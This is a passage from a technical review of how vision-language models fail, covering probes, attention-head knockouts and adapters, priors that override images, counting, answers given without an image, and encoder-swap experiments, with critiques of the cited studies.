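For exact copies, the answer position contains more of the correct answer than the model gives. Zhang tested whether the output uses that signal by editing the vector h at the answer position:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) P(h − μ).

Here P keeps only the three dimensions that the probe uses, and μ is the average vector. Setting γ to 0 removes the signal, and setting it to 2 or 4 amplifies it. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than when Zhang edited random dimensions. Amplifying a weak signal on the path to the output should have increased its effect, so Zhang concludes that the answer the probe reads is not on that path.

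As a control, Zhang also pushed the vector directly towards a letter the model had not chosen, at eight times the natural strength of the probe's signal. This switched only 2.8% of squiggle answers in Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.8% in InternVL3.5-8B, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. The layer can affect the answer, but edits of this size rarely do, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Removing or amplifying the signal also made no difference on the same-scene task, which Qwen3-VL-8B mostly gets right. The edits show that the probe's signal is off the output path, but they don't explain why the model succeeds on one task and fails on the other.

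On semantic matches, the privileged probe outscores the input-matched probe by 25.9 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 points in Gemma-3-12B, so the gap is not limited to Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang finds no sign in any of the three models that this extra information reaches the answer position. However, the input-matched probe missed some of the information available in InternVL3.5-8B, where it scored 31.0% and calibration using only four output numbers scored 36.9%. Any hidden signal would have to be one that neither the input-matched probe nor calibration detects.

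Both cases are utilisation failures under the definition used to estimate μ, because the image tokens contain the evidence. Together, the edits and readouts distinguish a failure where the model computes a result but doesn't use it in its output from one where the model barely makes the comparison.

### The heads that compare

Zhang then looked for the attention heads that carry out the comparison. Using squiggles set aside for development, Zhang scored each head by how strongly a candidate in the second image attended to its counterpart in the first. Zhang then used knockouts to decide how many of the top-scoring heads to keep, settling on 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

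Blocking these heads' attention from the second image to the first lowered accuracy on copies by 15.2 points in Qwen and 24.2 in InternVL. But after the blocking, about half of Qwen's items had vectors of abnormal length. In a subset of 500 items, accuracy fell by 17.4 points overall, but by only 3.1 among items whose vectors stayed in the normal range. Most of the effect in Qwen could therefore have been an artefact.

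To rule this out, Zhang kept the total attention to the first image the same but either spread it evenly or shuffled it among the image's tokens. Qwen's vectors for copies then almost always stayed in the normal range, but the drop remained. The table gives the accuracy loss in points. The controls are ten random sets of heads from the same layers and three sets with similar total attention to the first image.

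| Model and task | Blocked | Spread evenly | Shuffled | Largest drop in any control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exact copies | 17.4 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, same scene | 21.2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, semantic matches | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, exact copies | 22.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, same scene | 16.2 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, semantic matches | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

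This is strong evidence that the heads matter for copies and same-scene points, especially because Zhang selected them using squiggles and they proved just as important for photographs. Disturbing them has little effect on semantic matches. A knockout works by removing a computation, so it can't locate a comparison that the model isn't making.

The attention patterns may explain why the heads help so little with semantic matches. In Qwen, for copies, the correct candidate attended to the marked location about ten times as strongly as the wrong candidates did. The ratio was 1.9 for the same scene and 1.3 for semantic matches. The marker itself attracted the wrong candidates' attention. When Zhang drew identical markers at those candidates' true counterparts, much of their attention moved there. Sharpening the heads' attention did not improve accuracy, so the heads seem to need a better measure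 of similarity.

### Training the heads

Removing attention couldn't reveal the missing semantic comparison, so Zhang tried to create it by adding adapters, which are small trainable components, to the frozen model. The adapters changed how the selected heads match queries to keys. Zhang trained each adapter on 2,000 semantic matches, and the table shows accuracy on new matches.

| What the adapter could change | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
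|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | .430 | .354 |
| The selected heads | .712 | .605 |
| Random heads in the same layers | .677 | .584 |
| Heads with similar attention to the first image | .679 | .580 |
| Attention in all layers, with a similar number of parameters | .792 | .728 |

Training random heads produces most of the jump from .430 to .712, so the jump alone does not confirm the diagnosis. The selected heads beat random ones by only 3.6 points in Qwen and 2.1 in InternVL. These differences are statistically reliable, so the choice of heads does matter. Without this comparison, though, an investigator would have greatly overestimated how precisely the result located the fault. The unrestricted adapter did better than the selected heads, but that matters more for choosing a repair than for finding the fault.

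Zhang tested more directly whether the unrestricted adapter works through the same heads by copying those heads' attention patterns from the adapted model into the base model, changing nothing else. Over three training runs, this recovered 35–51% of the adapter's gain in Qwen and 21–30% in InternVL. Copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%. Conversely, putting the base model's patterns into the adapted model removed only 13–17% of the gain in Qwen and 2–5% in InternVL. Changing these heads' attention is therefore enough to produce a substantial part of the improvement, but the adapted model can get most of its gain without that change.

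Zhang also separated the heads' weights from the vectors they receive. Applying the base model's head weights to the adapted model's vectors reproduced 83% of the transplant's effect in Qwen and 86% in InternVL, so the unrestricted adapter had mainly changed the vectors reaching the heads. The weak semantic comparison can therefore be corrected in at least two places, in the heads or before them, and the experiments don't identify either as the original source of the fault. For exact copies, the heads already compare well, but Zhang has not yet traced where the result is lost before the output.

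## When does the language model override or misreport what the image shows?

In the exact-copy task, Qwen3-VL-8B computed a match, but its answer did not reflect it. This misreporting is one of three faults on the language side of a VLM. A model may also answer from prior expectation, calling a blue banana yellow because bananas usually are, or write a fluent answer with no usable image. A wrong answer can look the same in all three cases, so researchers need different experiments to expose each fault.

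### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

Language models learn from text that chickens have two legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested what happens when a picture contradicts such knowledge. They gave birds a third leg, added a stripe to the logo or removed a chess piece from the board, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions raised the average accuracy, because the models scored 50.87% on them, about chance. They averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks, and only 2.12% on the one about animal legs.

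Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. The stripes were as visible as before, which suggests that the model's prior caused the drop. Removing the background had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 38.14% and cutting the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background makes the model more likely to give the familiar answer. The background may also make the details harder to see.

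Some of this bias comes from the image rather than from text. One task used grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers matched the pattern. The grids were invented for the task, so the models could not have read about them, and their expectation that the pattern would hold came from the image.

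Vo and colleagues suspect that the language model causes the errors, because linear probes on VLM image encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. But the five tested models are closed, so the probes must have used other models' encoders. A probe may also pick up traces of the editing software instead of the extra leg.

### Illusions with the answer reversed

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. VLMs often answer correctly that they are the same size, perhaps because they have memorised the illusion. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered 27 such illusions so that the correct answer changed. They also made matched controls without the parts that create the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. For each image they asked two opposite questions ("same?" and "different?") and gave credit only if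 both answers were right. They then compared the two drops in accuracy:

R = |A_original − A_altered| for illusions / |A_original − A_altered| for controls.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the 15 models.

| Model | Illusion, original → altered | Control, original → altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 → 4.45 | 96.55 → 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 → 27.55 | 88.97 → 49.17 | 1.01 |
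| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17 → 17.83 | 91.72 → 23.83 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.21 → 47.41 | 55.86 → 66.14 | 0.12 |

Sun and colleagues interpret an R above 1 as memory overriding vision, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and an R below 1 as weak vision. GPT-5 fits the first description because it judged about half of the altered controls correctly but almost none of the altered illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also failed most of the altered controls, which had no famous illusion to recall, so weak vision probably explains much of its failure.

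R can be misleading without the accuracies it is calculated from. Sun and colleagues use R to class GPT-5 Nano as limited by perception, yet it scored highest of all 15 models on the altered controls. Its R is low because its accuracy on illusions hardly changed.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. With this prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions rose by 63.97 points for altered images and fell by 84.30 points for originals. This result would also appear if the prompt merely made GPT-5 answer "different" almost every time. Sun and colleagues describe it as a switch from memory to visual analysis, but a model that compared the circles would still get the originals right. Only the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL improved on both kinds of image.

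### Blue bananas inside the model

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, whose patching experiments traced the colour in the answer to the image tokens, also tested whether wrong answers start from weaker visual evidence. They showed ten VLMs 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, from a dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). At each decoder layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position and compared the score of the object's colour in the picture with that of its usual colour.

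On average, the pictured colour took the lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the decoder, depending on the model. At the last layer, it was ahead in 58% of cases for InternVL2-8B and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Larger versions did better, with the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 reaching 87%.

The researchers measured the visual evidence as the distance between the model's vectors for the altered picture and for a normal one, ‖h_altered − h_normal‖. The average distance when the model answered with the pictured colour was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average when it did not. Linear probes could also identify the colour early in the decoder, about equally well in both groups. Across seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the gap between the two colours' final scores, but only 0.198 with the distance. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models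 encode the colour but fail at *arbitration*, the choice between what the image shows and what the model expects.

The similar distances are evidence that the models did register the colour. The correlation with the final scores adds little, because a success means by definition that the pictured colour has the higher final score. By this measure, InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of the 493 pictures, but its accuracy was 83.6% in a later test on 293 of the same pictures, so many of the supposed failures may have been correct answers.

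In that later test, the researchers tried to repair the errors by adding the average difference between the vectors for altered and normal pictures to the model's vectors. At the best layers, this and a more selective version raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. In InternVL2-8B, the third layer worked best, while the layer where the pictured colour usually becomes the leading answer gave a gain of at most 0.3 points. Strengthening the visual difference early could help whether the decoder had given too little weight to a clear signal or received a weak one, so the repair doesn't show which caused the errors.

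### A strong prior or a weak signal?

A prior can win because the visual signal is too weak to beat it, in which case the fault is shared between the stages that supply the signal and the decoder that weighs it. A simple model shows why the answer alone can't settle this. Let the model's preference for "blue" over "yellow" be

s = βe + π,

where π is its preference without the image, e is the strength of the visual evidence and β is the weight the decoder gives that evidence. Suppose π is −3. With e = 2 and β = 1, the total is −1 and the model answers "yellow" because the evidence is weak. With e = 4 and β = 0.5, the total is also −1, but now the decoder has underweighted evidence that would otherwise have won.

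Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, fitted an equation of this form to four open VLMs. Each of 2,765 questions came with an image and a text passage that supported different answers, so the equation had a separate term for each source:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π.

One study blurred the images and replaced words in the passages by varying amounts. Image and passage weights fitted on cases with at most one degraded source predicted the models' preferences when both were degraded, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.69 and 0.86. A rule that followed the more confident source did worse, at 0.45 to 0.61. Under the fitted equation, a model can give the image more weight and still follow the passage if the passage supplies much stronger evidence.

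This method doesn't apply directly to the blue banana. Barua and colleagues estimate e_V from the model's preference when it has only the image. The blue banana case has no passage, so that preference is what needs explaining, and it can't show whether e or β is too small.

To separate the effects of the visual signal and the prior, researchers have to vary each while holding the other fixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) comes close to doing this. The study recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a banana purple, and then removed the colour from the whole picture in steps. It asked six VLMs either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?"

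On the clean pictures, naming the object lowered the probability of the pictured colour by 0.04 to 0.09. For objects with no usual colour, naming had no effect or a small one in the opposite direction. The picture was the same in both versions of the question, so the drop is an effect of the prior. As the shared-fault explanation predicts, the drop also grew as the colour faded in five of the six models, from 6–12% of the probability without the name to 10–36% at the fourth level.

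Using the word "object" doesn't remove the prior, however, because the shape still identifies a banana. A stricter experiment would put the same purple, at the same strength, on a banana and on something with no usual colour, such as a balloon. It would also measure the colour signal with a probe trained only on objects with no usual colour. If the probe detected the purple equally well on both, and the model named the balloon's colour reliably but called the banana yellow, the prior would be overriding an adequate signal. If the probe and the model's answers about the balloon also became unreliable at that strength, the weak signal would be part of the cause.

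A model's prior knowledge doesn't always override the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asked five models for prior knowledge about objects while showing them altered pictures. Accuracy fell from 86–96% when the picture and the knowledge agreed to 17.7–55.7% when they conflicted, because the models reported what the picture showed. Some robot policies likewise follow the scene and ignore a changed instruction.

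### The right count and the wrong number

A model may also write a wrong answer when its vectors contain the correct one and no familiar expectation misleads it. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in counting in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They tested InternVL2 (1 and 4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (2 and 8 billion) on synthetic images of one to nine separate objects on a white background, and on CountBench, a set of real photographs.

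They trained three kinds of probe on the vector at the last text position, with no annotated locations. These predicted the true count, the number the model would write, and whether that number would be wrong. Probes for the true count scored above 80% F1, except for the simplest design, which fitted the count as a single number. InternVL2-1B answered only 24–30% of the synthetic questions correctly. Probes could also read the true count at earlier layers than the model's own answer.

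The error probes scored above 90% F1 on InternVL2-1B. But if F1 refers to the detection of errors, even a detector that flagged every answer would score about 85%, because the model was wrong so often.

To compare the probes for the true count and the written number, the researchers looked at the directions in the model's vectors that each one uses. From each probe's weights they extracted a set of k main directions, U_true and U_out, and averaged the similarities between the two sets:

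alignment = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_k) / k,

where the ρ values are the singular values of U_trueᵀU_out. A score of 1 means that the probes use the same directions, and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. Nonlinear probes scored near 0 and linear ones higher, though still well short of 1. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the model encodes the correct count along directions that are only weakly connected to its output.

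This score needs a baseline because two probes can solve the same task with quite different weights in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on two of the four synthetic datasets, so its two probes had nearly the same labels there. Low alignment on those datasets would reflect how the probes were trained more than a misreported count.

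The researchers then tested whether the count directions influence the answer. In InternVL2-1B, they changed the vector x at the last prompt position to

x′ = x + α · rms(x) · (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖,

where w_true and w_answer are the probe's weights for the true count and for the model's original answer, rms(x) is the typical size of the numbers in x, and α sets the strength. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. On two other datasets it rose by 6 to 8 points, while random directions did not help.

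So the direction affects the answer. But the gain does not show that the model's own signal was enough to correct its errors, because the researchers supplied the true count in the formula. Even with this help, more than half of the answers remained wrong. A better control than a random direction would steer the model equally strongly towards an incorrect count.

A second intervention did not use the true count. When an error probe flagged an answer as wrong, the researchers showed the model that answer and added, "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in InternVL2-4B, from 34.62% to 50.21%, but challenging every answer worked just as well there (50.85%), so the gain came from the second attempt rather than from the probe. The probe mattered more for InternVL2-1B, where challenging only the flagged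 answers raised accuracy from 26.50% to 31.80%, while challenging every answer on the same images lowered it to 23.50%.

White backgrounds also remove the need to decide what to count, which is a major source of counting errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecoyCount* that frontier models scored below 50% on their counting test, and that visual cues to the intended way of counting improved accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points. If such a cue corrects an error, the model is unlikely to have counted correctly and then reported the wrong number.

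### Attention to the right region

Attention patterns also provide evidence of misreporting. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer. In several VLM families, deeper decoder layers attended more to the image tokens in that region than to other image tokens, even when the model answered incorrectly.

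The researchers used this pattern to edit the picture. They chose the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the annotations on a small sample, averaged that attention over the image and smoothed the result into a mask m between 0 and 1. They then multiplied each pixel by

0.5 + 0.5m,

which leaves the most attended areas unchanged and darkens the rest to as little as half their brightness. On four tests of reading text in documents, graphics and photographs, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

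The masks for the four LLaVA and InternVL models came from Qwen2.5-VL, so those models' gains, including the largest (38.5% to 49.6% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B), don't show that their own attention was in the right place. The four Qwen and Gemma models still gained about 5.5 points on average.

A model can attend to an image region without understanding its content. An attention weight shows which image token the model drew on, but not what information that token supplied or what later layers did with it. If the encoder has blurred an 8 into something like a 3, the decoder can give the digit all its attention and still answer "3". The model may also attend to a printed number because it looks like text, before identifying which number it is.

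*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from one counting error. LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92 for a photograph of three baseball players, while the visual encoder's attention formed three peaks. The paper concludes that the encoder correctly identified three regions and that the error arose in the projection into language. A person can count three peaks on the attention map, but no experiment in this example shows that the model had represented the number three.

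Darkening the rest of the picture doesn't locate the fault either, because the edited picture goes through the whole model again and the encoder has fewer distracting details to process. Liu and colleagues show that a model's attention can help correct its answers, but the correction may happen before the decoder.

### Answers about images that are not there

A model can also describe an image it never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without supplying any picture. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90–100% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases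 far more often than it reported a normal result, so a failed upload could lead to a confident diagnosis of a disease such as melanoma.

Models can also answer correctly without seeing the image. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their normal accuracy when the images were removed. This ratio overstates how much they can infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without them, a ratio of 63%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 45% of its advantage over chance.

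GPT-5.1 scored lower in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, and higher in only five, when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues think a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if the image were there. An instruction to guess may also make it reason less carefully. In either case, a blind baseline that asks for guesses can underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

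To see how well a model could score using only such patterns, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the pictures than without them. The results do not show that models ignore images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that. But the results do mean that a detailed description of a fracture is no evidence that the model used the X-ray, even when the diagnosis is correct.

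## What does replacing or retraining one component show?

Blocking attention or editing vectors disturbs a finished model. Researchers can also build the model again with one part exchanged and see which errors disappear. An encoder swap has four steps:

1. Choose a language model, a training set and a training procedure, and hold them fixed.
2. Attach one encoder, train the connector and record the answers on a test.
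3. Attach a different encoder, train a new connector in the same way and record the answers again.
4. Compare the two sets of answers question by question.

Swapping the encoder also means replacing the connector, because the new encoder's vectors may differ in length and use different directions for the same content. Many training recipes also continue training the language model after the connector is in place, so the two finished models share only the language model they started from.

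The last step matters because a total score doesn't show which answers changed. A rise from 50 to 54 correct answers in 100 may come from four repaired errors, or from twelve repaired errors and eight new ones. In the second case, the new encoder has weaknesses that the old one lacked.

### Pictures that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case against the encoder. Most open VLMs then used CLIP as their encoder. The researchers searched for pairs of images that had similar vectors in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They inspected each pair by hand, wrote questions about the visible difference and put them to VLMs. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both images. All the models tested, including GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

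This makes CLIP a plausible source of the errors, but it doesn't show that the detail was missing from what the decoder received. The search compared one vector per image, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that this vector can lose details that the patch vectors keep. Two vectors can also be very similar overall but differ in a direction that a decoder could learn to use.

*Cambrian-1* (2024), from an overlapping group, compared vision encoders by attaching each one to a language model and ranking the encoders by how well the combined models answered. On its vision benchmark, encoders trained with captions, such as CLIP, scored higher than image-only encoders such as DINOv2. But the encoders were pretrained and differed in much more than their use of captions. For example, CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion image–caption samples, counting repeats, while the original DINO was trained on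 384 million images.

### Two encoders from the same photographs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference by training both encoders themselves, with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and 20 passes through the data. Only CLIP was trained on the captions. The two encoders were about equally good at general recognition, with linear probes scoring 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO on ImageNet, a standard test of object categories. CLIP was much better at identifying car models, scoring 74.7% to DINO's 54.1%.

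The researchers then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, trained both VLMs in the same way and tested them on 20 question sets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Type of question | With CLIP | With DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| General questions | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |

When the data is held equal, most of CLIP's supposed advantage disappears. The remaining advantage is 7.5 points on reading text, averaged over two of the 20 sets. The paper's introduction gives tables and charts as examples of where CLIP helps, but its results show no difference there.

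For the reading errors, this is better evidence of an encoder problem than the confusable pairs are, because swapping the encoder changed the outcome. It doesn't show whether DINO discards the shapes of letters or keeps them in a form that LLaVA's fairly short training can't teach the decoder to use. The result also comes from small encoders, and Liu and colleagues name the 10 million images as the study's main limitation.

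### Encoders that outperform their own VLMs

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares four vision encoders with the VLMs built on them. The VLMs differ only in their encoder (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP or a network trained to classify ImageNet) and its connector. According to the paper, the developers froze both the encoder and the language model, Vicuna, and trained only the connector, so the encoder in each VLM is identical to the one tested on its own.

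The six tasks need no outside knowledge. In three of them, the model sees a marked point in one picture and must choose the matching point from four in another. The match may be the corresponding part of a similar object, the same spot under different light or from another viewpoint, or a part with the same function. The other tasks ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, and which picture shows a different object from the rest.

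For the direct readout, the researchers compared the encoder's vectors without any language model. On the point tasks, they chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to the one at the marked point. Only the depth task required training an extra network, which they did on a separate set of indoor scenes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the encoders. "Blind" is the VLM's score with a blank image.

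| Task (guessing) | DINOv2: readout | VLM | Blind | CLIP: readout | VLM | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part, similar object (25) | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Same spot, new light or view (25) | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same function (25) | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Closer object (50) | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Art style (50) | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
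| Odd object out (about 32.5) | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The drop from readout to VLM, averaged over the four encoders, is largest for matching the same spot under new conditions, at 45.5 points. Fu and colleagues name depth as the smallest drop, at 21.7 points, but in their own figures the drops are smaller for matching corresponding parts (about 15 points) and for function (about 17). InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, showed the same kind of drop.

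DINOv2 has the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it is not the best on any of them. Fu and colleagues conclude that encoder rankings like the one in *Cambrian-1* can be misleading. Their warning is sound, but the difference between the readout and VLM rankings is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the order of four VLMs that all score near chance is mostly noise.

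The readout also gets considerable help on the point tasks. The researchers gave it the coordinates of the marked points and a rule for comparing them, while the VLM had to find the circles, read the letters and work out the comparison from a prompt. In Zhang's later matching experiments on photographs, a probe without the locations did no better than the model. The VLMs were also at a disadvantage because they received several pictures stitched into one. On the odd-object task, the researchers also tried models that accept separate pictures. Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, and 45.2% with one worked example, which is above chance but below every encoder's readout.

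### Features, prompts and fine-tuning

Fu and colleagues ran three follow-up tests to find the point of failure. In one, they checked whether the features deteriorate as they pass through the model by applying the same readouts to the image tokens after the connector and at each decoder layer, on four of the tasks. The readouts mostly kept working. The sharpest drops came at the decoder's last layer, where DINOv2's tokens lost much of their information about function and style. In the VLM with the ImageNet encoder, style became easier to read in the later layers, although only 53.0% of the model's answers were correct.

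Next, they tested whether better prompts would help. They put 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors in front of the question, rather than rewording it, and optimised these vectors on 1,000 examples of the task with everything else frozen. Accuracy rose slightly, and using more than a few vectors added almost nothing.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model separately, each with 16.7 million trainable parameters. Tuning the language model gave the highest accuracy on most tasks. After this tuning, the model also attended to the marked points, which no layer or head had done consistently in the original model. The improvement was less notable for the odd object out.

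The researchers also measured how far each model's mix of answers was from the correct mix. If p is the share of each letter among the model's answers and q its share among the correct ones, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|.

A perfect model has a distance of 0. If the four letters are equally common, a model that always answers "A" has a distance of 0.75.

| Task | Original | Encoder tuned | Connector tuned | Language model tuned |
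|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part, similar object | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| Same spot, new light or view | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.121 |
| Same function | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| Closer object | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Art style | 0.259 | 0.474 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Odd object out | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.069 |

The original models chose certain letters too often, much as they did with a blank image, and tuning the language model largely removed this bias. Fu and colleagues write that tuning the other two parts does little to reduce it, but this understates the effect of tuning the connector, which brought most of the same improvement on the art style and odd-object-out tasks. The distance doesn't measure whether individual answers are correct, because a model that picks letters at random in the right proportions would score 0.

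From all this, Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the limiting factor on these tasks.

### Why the part that responds best may not be the faulty one

If researchers freeze the encoder, train only the decoder and reach high accuracy on new pictures, as with the coloured blocks, then the encoder's output contained enough information for the task. The reverse experiment is less conclusive. If tuning the encoder corrects the answers of a frozen decoder, the encoder's original output may have lacked the information, or it may have held it in a form the decoder couldn't use.

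But even when training the decoder corrects an error, the decoder may not have caused it. In the equation for the blue banana, s = βe + π, suppose the prior π is −3 and the evidence e is only 2 because the encoder registers blue faintly. With a weight β of 1, s is −1 and the model answers "yellow". A better encoder would raise e to 4, which makes s +1 and gives the right answer, but fine-tuning the decoder until β reaches 2 has the same effect. Takishita and colleagues observed this kind of compensation with damaged encoders.

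Fu and colleagues' comparison of the three parts was also uneven, despite the equal number of parameters. The language model combines the question with the image and outputs the answer letter, so a bias towards "A" is easiest to correct there. An encoder that never sees the question can counter the bias only by changing its image vectors in a way that happens to push the frozen language model towards other letters. This language model had also never been trained on images, so it had the most left to learn.

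A model may also fail from lack of practice, which is hard to assign to any one component. Shahgir and colleagues taught VLMs arbitrary names for new shapes, which closed much of the gap in matching them. Training directly on the matching task worked even better, although those models' vectors were less distinguishable by name. The two kinds of practice therefore improved the same skill in different ways, and both results are possible without any component having been defective beforehand.

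### What else changes in a swap

**Resolution and the number of tokens.** A new encoder often accepts larger images. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined each of 70 encoder versions with three small language models and trained all 210 VLMs with the same recipe. They included one SigLIP2 encoder at three resolutions, and the table shows its scores with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

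| Image width (pixels) | Patches | Average of 11 benchmarks | Questions about documents | Whether an object is present (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 51.40 | 17.54 | 91.60 |
| 384 | 576 | 53.12 | 22.49 | 91.58 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 54.97 | 26.22 | 84.91 |

The document score rises by almost nine points even though the architecture stays the same. A researcher who replaced a 256-pixel encoder with a different 512-pixel one could easily attribute this gain to the new encoder's design rather than its higher resolution. Higher resolution doesn't improve every score, and the POPE score falls.

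Resolution and token count rise together here, but Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They replaced the encoder with a small four-layer network that turns patches directly into decoder inputs. With 224-pixel training images, this network scored 8.5 points below the encoder on visual questions. It matched the encoder when it compressed 640-pixel images into the same number of tokens, 256.

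**Closeness to language.** A language model can learn to use some encoders' vectors more easily than others. Yang and colleagues measured each encoder's closeness to language by finding each image's nearest neighbours in the encoder's vectors and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's vectors. The score is the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share. Across the 70 encoders, the score's rank correlation with the finished VLM's performance was 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the language model. The correlation for the accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder was only 0.48 to 0.59.

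The strong correlation depends on how the researchers prepared the vectors. An earlier version of the measure, without their rescaling and patch-by-patch comparison, gave a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.47. The correlation could also have a common cause, such as caption training that improves both the encoder's content and its match with language. Still, the result suggests that a poor score after a swap may reflect unfamiliar vectors more than missing visual detail. That would fit DINOv2, which has strong readouts but produces weak VLMs.

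An encoder that classifies images better doesn't guarantee a better VLM either. When Brown and colleagues pretrained an encoder for longer, its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 84.4%. After identical multimodal training, the VLMs with longer-trained encoders answered visual questions no better than the VLM whose encoder had the shortest pretraining.

If researchers also train the new encoder inside the VLM, they are no longer comparing the original encoders. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) keeps every encoder frozen for this reason, noting that fine-tuning can be unstable and mixes the effects of architecture and training. However, freezing biases the comparison towards encoders that already suit a language model.

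*OneVision-Encoder* (2026) addresses a related imbalance. It compares its own encoder with one from Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained with a language model. The researchers therefore trained their own encoder with a language model, then detached it before comparing the two under the same fine-tuning. Both encoders had then been trained with a language model, but not necessarily to the same extent.

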